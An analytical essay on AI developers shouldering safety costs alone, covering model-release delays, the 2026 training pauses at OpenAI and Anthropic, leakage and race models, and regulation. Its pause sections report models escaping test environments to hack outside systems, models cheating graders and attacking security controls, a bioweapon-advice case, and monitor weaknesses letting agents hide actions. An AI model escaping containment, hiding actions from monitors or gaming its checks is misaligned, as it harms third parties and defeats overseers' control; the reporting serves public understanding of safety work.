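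The 2022 delay was also a weak guide to Anthropic's later decisions. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time. Critics said Anthropic had privately given the impression that it would not push the frontier, and accused it of going back on that. One participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* mostly believed that senior staff had given that impression, although nobody could quote them. The same participant did not think Anthropic had broken its commitments on releasing models. People had treated the costly decision in 2022 as part of the evidence for how Anthropic would always behave, but a single delay could not guarantee that.

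Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board, and the report's praise for a competitor led to a confrontation with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Decoder, citing a *New Yorker* source, reports that he then tried to have her removed. Toner said that matters came to a head after the report, according to Fortune (2024), but she said the board fired Altman because, over years, its members had become unable to believe him. The dispute shows that Altman took a comparison of safety records seriously enough to fight over it.

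### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had concluded the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models.

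Outsiders can check a warning about a model's hacking ability more easily than they could check OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. This matters because critics can easily reply to such an announcement that an AI company has given this warning before and nothing happened. OpenAI could show that people found GPT-2's writing credible, but the harm depended on whether propagandists would bother to use it. An independent laboratory can test hacking more directly, by giving a model access to a copy of a protected computer system and seeing whether it breaks in. The results would help show whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities.

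Even a strong result would not prove that restricting access works. Whether it works depends on how quickly Glasswing's partners repair the weaknesses they find and how soon another company releases a comparable model. The programme at least gives the partners a specific task while access is restricted. In 2019 OpenAI delayed GPT-2 mainly to allow time for study and discussion, which helped researchers understand the problem but left the public no better protected against fake text.

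Mentions of GPT-2 in arguments about Mythos would also be weak evidence that the earlier episode had discredited safety work, because someone who already distrusts AI companies may cite GPT-2 as a convenient example. Despite the 2019 episode, the US government took the danger seriously enough to impose its export controls on Mythos two months after the announcement.

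## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI restarted, had another incident in September and paused again. These pauses interrupted the development of new models, unlike the delayed releases of GPT-2 and the first Claude, which were already finished.

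Most of the training they stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever scored well. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so a model can do damage outside the company while it is still in training. Withholding the finished model would not prevent that.

### The incidents and the pauses

Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face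 attack.

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents and the pauses that followed.

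OpenAI's next incident came on 20 September. A configuration error gave a model in training internet access it was not supposed to have, and the model reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI responded with a wider pause.

| | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
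| OpenAI's first pause | RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Stronger isolation and monitoring, plus more evidence that models behaved as intended before the largest run |
| Anthropic's pauses | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; Anthropic's own tests, briefly; higher-risk RL, for several weeks | Lower-risk training | New monitoring, and a manual review of some high-risk tasks |
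| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Customer products | Repairs to weaknesses found in a search for escape routes, and training without internet access |

OpenAI disclosed the first pause after it was over. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, when the largest run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the large run had restarted, though some small experimental runs had not, and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

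OpenAI slowed work on Astra to comply with its own framework, which required it to hold up the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, but it still paused some training that summer. A serious incident can evidently make a company pause without such a promise.

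The second pause overlapped with OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirms that the company held the model back.

### What outsiders could check

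The closest thing to an outside inspection came from two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the company's code and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

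Their exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August but covered the monitoring system only as it existed on or before 21 July. They did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making during the exercise, which were the main reason to think it could safely resume. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. These restrictions kept readers from judging how serious the weaknesses were, though some restrictions are understandable because AI companies worry that outside evaluators might carry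 secrets to rivals.

Anthropic announced that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents. Anthropic's account of the pauses gives no start or end dates and does not estimate how much training stopped, so an outsider could not tell from it whether "several weeks" of paused RL was a large or small interruption.

OpenAI ended its second pause on 1 October, but outsiders could not read how it had changed its defences until 23 October, when it published its detailed account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, had set the company a higher standard by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this documentation, and said it aspired to full safety cases,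 the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that something is safe.

### Whether the first pause was half-committed

OpenAI used its two-week pause to make its research systems harder to escape from and to monitor more of what its models did. The September incident suggests that the company did better at monitoring than at containment.

The monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI knew about that attack,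 but not the September breach, when it expanded the system. The quick response in September let staff investigate while the training run was still under way.

Monitoring can also fail if a model conceals what it is doing. The system relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites OpenAI's earlier finding that reading this reasoning does not catch all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. A fast alarm in September does not show that the system would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

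The containment work was less complete. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed some of the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept others for purposes such as logging and identity checks. It later set teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of the weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI did not find an easy route that would also have let an agent hide from its monitors.

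The second pause is the closest thing to a fuller version of the first. It was three days shorter, but it covered more kinds of work, and OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to search for weaknesses. The better results seem to have come from what OpenAI did during the pause, so waiting longer in August might have achieved little by itself. But OpenAI could have searched more thoroughly before restarting its largest run, and in that respect the first pause was half-committed.

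Even a thorough search might not have prevented the September incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train. A system that was secure in August can have a new configuration error in September. A company can use a pause to repair its existing systems, but it needs continual checks to catch errors that its researchers introduce later.

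OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of very hard hacking tests, the models could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so the pause can't explain much of it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later suggests that good behaviour in one model does not carry over reliably to the next.

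### Anthropic's repairs before the summer

Anthropic had made a larger and better documented sacrifice in the spring. By then it was creating RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, faster than it could check them. Some gave high scores for cheating, and others contained tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and reinstated those only after repairing them.

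About 150 product engineers moved from their usual work to a separate security drive, as did some researchers who had been training models. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic put many people into the security drive and gave them demanding targets, but it admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the three incidents it reported in July took place. This is good evidence of partial commitment because it comes from the company itself. The gap may have been an oversight, since Anthropic had little apparent reason to protect its training systems while knowingly leaving its tests exposed.

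Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work on long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and that the company paused internal access to it.

Anthropic then ran an experiment that helps show what its work on RL environments achieved. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

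The experiment supports Anthropic's claim that removing faulty environments made its models safer. It probably overstates the benefit, because every environment in the experiment was faulty or open to cheating, compared with a little over a tenth of those Anthropic checked during the freeze. The checks also left some faulty environments in use, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

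### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its most specific published figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, the extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

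The delay to Astra is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date. OpenAI began releasing the model less than four weeks after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level, so the warning can't have delayed it for long. GPT-6.1 Astra was more clearly delayed. In November OpenAI also acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases.

The measures affect customers too. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that it expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. If the system that monitors for unauthorised actions stops a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but for a business using the model through its own software, the task ends.

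Neither company's account of its pauses mentions lost customers or revenue, and other parts of OpenAI's business kept growing. Forlini reports that research outside the pause and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter about the first pause, announced that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. In early September OpenAI said it had built a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that every category of research activity OpenAI tracked had increased since the start of the year.

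The pauses therefore set back particular projects without stopping either company's expansion. For OpenAI, the second pause and the shelved model probably mattered more than the first pause, because the second pause halted nearly all work on its most capable models and the shelved model had been due for release within weeks.

OpenAI's tests of its own defences also benefited people outside the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, during these tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security risk, but they released the fix only after OpenAI warned them.

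### How people judged the pauses

The first public comparisons made OpenAI look like the more cautious company. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

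But Anthropic had also paused some training after the July incidents, and disclosed this only on 31 August. Its earlier statement may still have been true, since a company can stop some risky tasks without pausing a whole model. Until the disclosure, though, people comparing the two companies lacked an important fact. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an online commentary on the August disclosure, treats the RL pause as the most significant of Anthropic's measures, but judges it smaller than OpenAI's pause and notes how little Anthropic said about it.

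OpenAI's first announcement may have been partly publicity. It came after an embarrassing attack, when the company had much to gain from looking responsible, and the pause it described had already ended. Sam Altman presented the slowdown as proof that OpenAI kept its word, writing that it had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. The later decisions are harder to explain as publicity, because a company interested only in its image would have had little reason to halt most work on its best models a second time or to give up a planned release.

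The pauses do not seem to have discredited safety work. Business Standard reports that the incidents, together with warnings from within the industry, pushed the debate about AI safety into the mainstream. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gives them reason to distrust its control of its models, but hardly to want less safety work. Karnofsky had feared that people would think a company alarmist if it paused alone before the danger was obvious. These pauses don't test that, because models had already broken into real companies and both developers paused within weeks of each other.

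### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its most capable models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead of the live internet, and intends to do so until it can reliably prevent unauthorised access. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, according to InfoCom. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. By then neither company was acting entirely alone, but both were still setting their own rules.

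Using stored web pages is easier than cutting a data centre off completely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that full separation would in effect require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

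## What changes when one company bears the cost

If every developer had to cut its data centres off from the internet, none would lose ground to a competitor that stayed connected. Who bears the burden of a safety measure affects how long it lasts, how much harm it prevents and who gets the blame if it fails.

### Who complains and who can end the measure

| Who pays | Who has reason to complain | Who can end the measure | Whose reputation suffers |
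|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People whose harmless requests fail, especially professionals | The company | The product and its maker, and possibly safety work in general |
| All developers under one rule | Companies and their lobbyists | Legislators or regulators | The government that made the rule |
| One company | Its investors and product teams | Its own leaders | The company, especially if it breaks a promise |

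When the burden of a safety measure falls on a company, the company will probably drop the measure quietly, because its leaders know what they are giving up and can usually end it without asking anyone. Users who bear the burden will probably turn against safety instead, since they see a filter's needless refusals but not the attacks it stops elsewhere.

There is little evidence that users react this way. The biologists and security staff who complained about over-refusal mostly wanted more accurate filters or an exemption. Other users can switch to another chatbot, which gives the company a commercial reason to fix the problem. For example, Meta removed Llama 2's strict system prompt after criticism.

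Companies have dropped safety measures they were paying for, sometimes openly. OpenAI never announced that its superalignment team wouldn't get the promised compute, whereas Anthropic published the policy that withdrew its promise to pause. A company can shrink a budget or a team without outsiders noticing, but it can't easily withdraw a published rule unnoticed.

A rule that covers every developer is harder to drop quietly, because a legislature has to vote or a regulator has to announce the change. But it also gives companies a shared reason to lobby against it. Small companies often have the strongest complaint, since an audit that costs every company the same takes a larger share of a small company's income.

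The source of the pressure also influences which measures a company chooses. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer worried about the risk itself, but able to give up only so much usefulness, will pick the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. A developer that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees will pick whatever satisfies them with the least loss of usefulness, which may do little for safety. The essay offers no data, but its reasoning explains how a company could give up a lot of usefulness and still end up with a half-committed measure.

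### A worked example of leakage

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to use AI models for harm, 30 of them with one company's model. The company installs a filter that blocks 80 per cent of those 30, or 24. If 60 per cent of the blocked attempts then succeed with a competitor's model, the filter has prevented only 9.6 harmful uses. If 90 per cent do, it has prevented 2.4.

The table adds an invented cost of $2.4 million a year for the company's filter. In the last row, every company installs the same filter, and together they pay $8 million, each in proportion to its share of the harmful uses.

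| | Uses blocked | Succeed elsewhere | Uses prevented | Cost per use prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, no leakage | 24 | 0 | 24 | $100,000 |
| One company, 60% leakage | 24 | 14.4 | 9.6 | $250,000 |
| One company, 90% leakage | 24 | 21.6 | 2.4 | $1 million |
| Every company | 80 | 0 | 80 | $100,000 |

If *L* is the rate of leakage, each prevented use costs 1/(1 − *L*) times what it would without leakage. The filter is equally good in every row and the company spends the same amount, but at 90 per cent leakage the company gets a tenth of the benefit.

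The last row slightly overstates the filters' benefit, because it is based on the assumption that anyone blocked by one company will fail everywhere. If the filters made independent mistakes and every blocked user tried one more company, 16 of the 80 would get through. The filters would then prevent 64 uses, at a cost of $125,000 each.

Leakage is low when competitors lack the capability that the user wants. If only one company's model can find serious flaws in well-protected software, an attacker who can't use it has to settle for a worse tool. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview relied on such a lead, so they may do little more than delay attackers until competitors catch up.

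Leakage is also low when competitors have similar safeguards, as some now do against biological weapons. It is very high when a capable open model is available, because anyone can download the model and run it without a filter, and no developer can withdraw it.

When one company stops causing a harm, its competitors don't always cause it instead. If a company stops a training run because its agents keep breaking into other organisations' systems, no competitor's agents break in as a result. In that case, the disadvantage of acting alone is that competitors may get ahead during the pause.

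### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which varies randomly between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

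A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. Cutting corners stops being worthwhile when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

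*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is more than 1.

The next table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 1, where the largest possible capability advantage is worth as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
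| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more hostility and more information all make a disaster more likely in this model. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak may gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The information in the model concerns capability, so this isn't necessarily an argument for secrecy about safety.

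The paper's assumptions are enough to work out what would happen if one developer refused to cut corners whatever the others did, though the paper doesn't examine this case. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and don't know their capabilities. Normally each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team insists on full safety and the other, not realising this, stays at 0.5, the less safe team wins seven times out of eight and the risk falls only to 44 per cent.

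If the other team knows about the promise and believes it, however, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take such large risks against a slower opponent. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the overall risk falls to about 12 per cent. With five teams, the other four keep racing one another, and the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent.

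These numbers aren't a guide to real probabilities, but they help explain the disagreement about Anthropic's old promise to pause. Critics who compared the promise to nuclear deterrence were thinking of something like the two-team race, while Karnofsky's doubts fit the five-team race.

The model has one finish line and one winner, so it leaves out smaller accidents that could frighten the teams into being more careful, as the Hugging Face attack did in 2026. It also treats every precaution as a handicap, but a reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* pointed out that developers may have to make a system safe in some respects before it works at all. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that set a minimum level of safety could change the outcome, since no team would have to fear that a rival was going below it.

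### Whether safety research helps reckless companies

A pessimistic argument from 2026 applies similar reasoning to safety research. Researchers keep finding new tests and safeguards that developers should use. Without a law, only cautious companies adopt them, which slows those companies down. Reckless companies keep their speed, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next generation faster. The research therefore helps put the most dangerous companies in the lead, unless advocates also win rules that apply to everyone.

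The argument's weakest step is the assumption that more safety research slows cautious companies. As Redwood Research points out, better techniques can let a developer get more safety for the same loss of usefulness. For example, Anthropic's newer biological filters needed a small fraction of the computing power of the old ones, so the research sped up a company that had already decided to run filters. The argument works better for measures that are bound to cause delay, such as pausing a training run.

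Caution hasn't obviously made Anthropic fall behind so far. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's at the time, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). One successful company doesn't disprove a general tendency, and a valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than how capable or careful a company is. But supporters of the argument expect a growing gap between cautious companies and their rivals, and they need some evidence that one is opening.

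Dario Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, one company's safeguard could prevent further harm by leading other companies to adopt it, which is the opposite of leakage.

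Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happened. He admits that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into both a race towards more powerful AI and a race towards a standard of safety he considers woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

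Even if the pessimists are right about uneven adoption, they have a better case for more political work than for less research, because a regulator can't require a test that nobody has developed.

### Calls for a shared slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors. Scientific American quotes its view that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". But Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because its competitors would keep going. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thought a pause would be meaningful only if several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions and could check that the others had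 stopped.

This was very different from the 2023 policy, which had promised a pause whatever anyone else did. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* calls the new position plausible at first sight but "fundamentally wrong", because it ignores many of the other effects a lone pause might have. Stopping could prompt governments to act or persuade a rival to be more careful, as in the two-team race, but nobody knows how likely that is.

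Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before the report, and it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the report. According to Fudan University, industry analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of seeking rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

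Releasing new models was consistent with what Anthropic had written, since it didn't think stopping alone would help much. Still, a company that offers to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing unless the others accept. The suspicion about freezing the competition is also reasonable, because a shared pause would burden developers unequally. The leader would keep its lead, and a new company might never get the chance to catch up.

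An open letter in July called for "pacing the frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices.
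2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. An evaluator in the office takes up staff time and may learn company secrets, but doesn't by itself slow the next model. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law had likewise limited what Responsible Care could do.

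Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman agreed to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. The governments that would have had to enforce a slowdown were much less interested. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

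Amodei did not want a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips. These positions make his plan easier to defend to the US government but make the Chinese government less likely to accept it. He wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws would take time.

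Even the first step proved difficult. By November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz judged that neither it nor OpenAI was giving the full access they had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect. He still thought the companies were doing something useful. By then Amodei was calling for a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits and limit the speed of AI development. He argued that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

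### How much a shared rule would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the American safety rules then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a leading model. His essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, considered laws like California's SB 53 and focused on the cost of testing models for catastrophic abilities.

Alexander guessed that METR spent $5 million a year and that Apollo Research, another nonprofit that runs such tests, spent $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work with better-paid staff. A future model might cost $25 billion or more to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent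 for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and technology for tracking chips.

Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If the lead depends on the ratio as his rule of thumb implies, America would lose less than a week. Selling China more advanced chips could reduce the advantage much further, to about two times, according to estimates he cites. He added that safety rules might help America, for example by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal model weights.

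In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. He thinks rules hurt a company most by slowing it down, because people who want to build something have to wait for those who check it. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but in his view slows the business by much more than that. He also fears that compliance work will put off talented young researchers and that rules tend to expand once an office exists to enforce them, as happened in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

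Krishnan's objection is partly about the size of the cost. Alexander's figure of 1 per cent already includes some allowance for delay, but it comes from a few informal conversations, and Krishnan offers no measurement of his own. Facebook presumably believes that its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify the friction they cause. A reader of Krishnan's essay doubted his point about talent, saying that many strong researchers had moved to Anthropic without ever having paid attention to the AI safety community.

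OpenAI's monitoring and its pauses in 2026 suggest that serious safeguards can cost more than Alexander estimated for the laws. His estimate is plausible for rules that require companies to test and report, but it is of little use for judging rules that would make them stop when a test goes badly.

For competition between American companies, the size of a shared cost matters less if it affects all of them in the same way. A charge on every developer leaves their ranking unchanged, whether it is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Both writers worry instead about competition with China, whose developers wouldn't share the cost because American rules don't cover them.

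### The European Union's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Any company that sells such a system in the EU must comply, wherever it is based, so European firms don't lose their home market to less careful foreign ones. Most of these duties were due in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July).

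Spreading the cost across an industry evidently doesn't prevent resistance. European politicians had complained that the rules held back growth, and companies had a common interest in a delay. The technical standards explaining how to comply were also late, which contributed to the delay. The amendment that delayed the rules also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so legislators weren't simply cutting back regulation.

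The EU's high-risk duties also apply much more widely than laws like SB 53, affecting thousands of companies that sell or use AI for ordinary purposes. Alexander makes a similar distinction between SB 53 and a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI for discrimination every year. He thinks the Colorado law could do much more damage to the economy, because a trillion-dollar developer can absorb a fixed cost more easily than a small business. The EU's postponement is therefore better evidence about broad rules than about rules for a handful of frontier developers.

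The EU at least made its decision public and set new dates, whereas a company that loses interest in its own safety measure doesn't have to do either.

### Anthropic's refusal of military terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US military tests whether a company will keep a restriction after it becomes expensive. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Claude became the first frontier model with permission to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

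On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. A formal decision on 3 March let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so the penalty could go well beyond the original contract.

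Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

- In California, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and permanently blocked one of the designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found it both invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for speaking publicly about AI policy.
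- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names the judges in the majority as Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court didn't think Anthropic had acted with hostile intent but held that the law didn't require such intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law did.

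The Pentagon pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had opposed as a breach of its terms. It feared that a refusal during a mission could lead to deaths, and the court found this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, but that didn't change the result. The judges also disagreed with the California court about the government's motive, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

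By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, but the designation remained in force. Contractors don't have to remove Claude from all their work. Mondaq advises that the duty begins when a Pentagon contracting officer gives written instructions, while National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the order as an active requirement for defence work.

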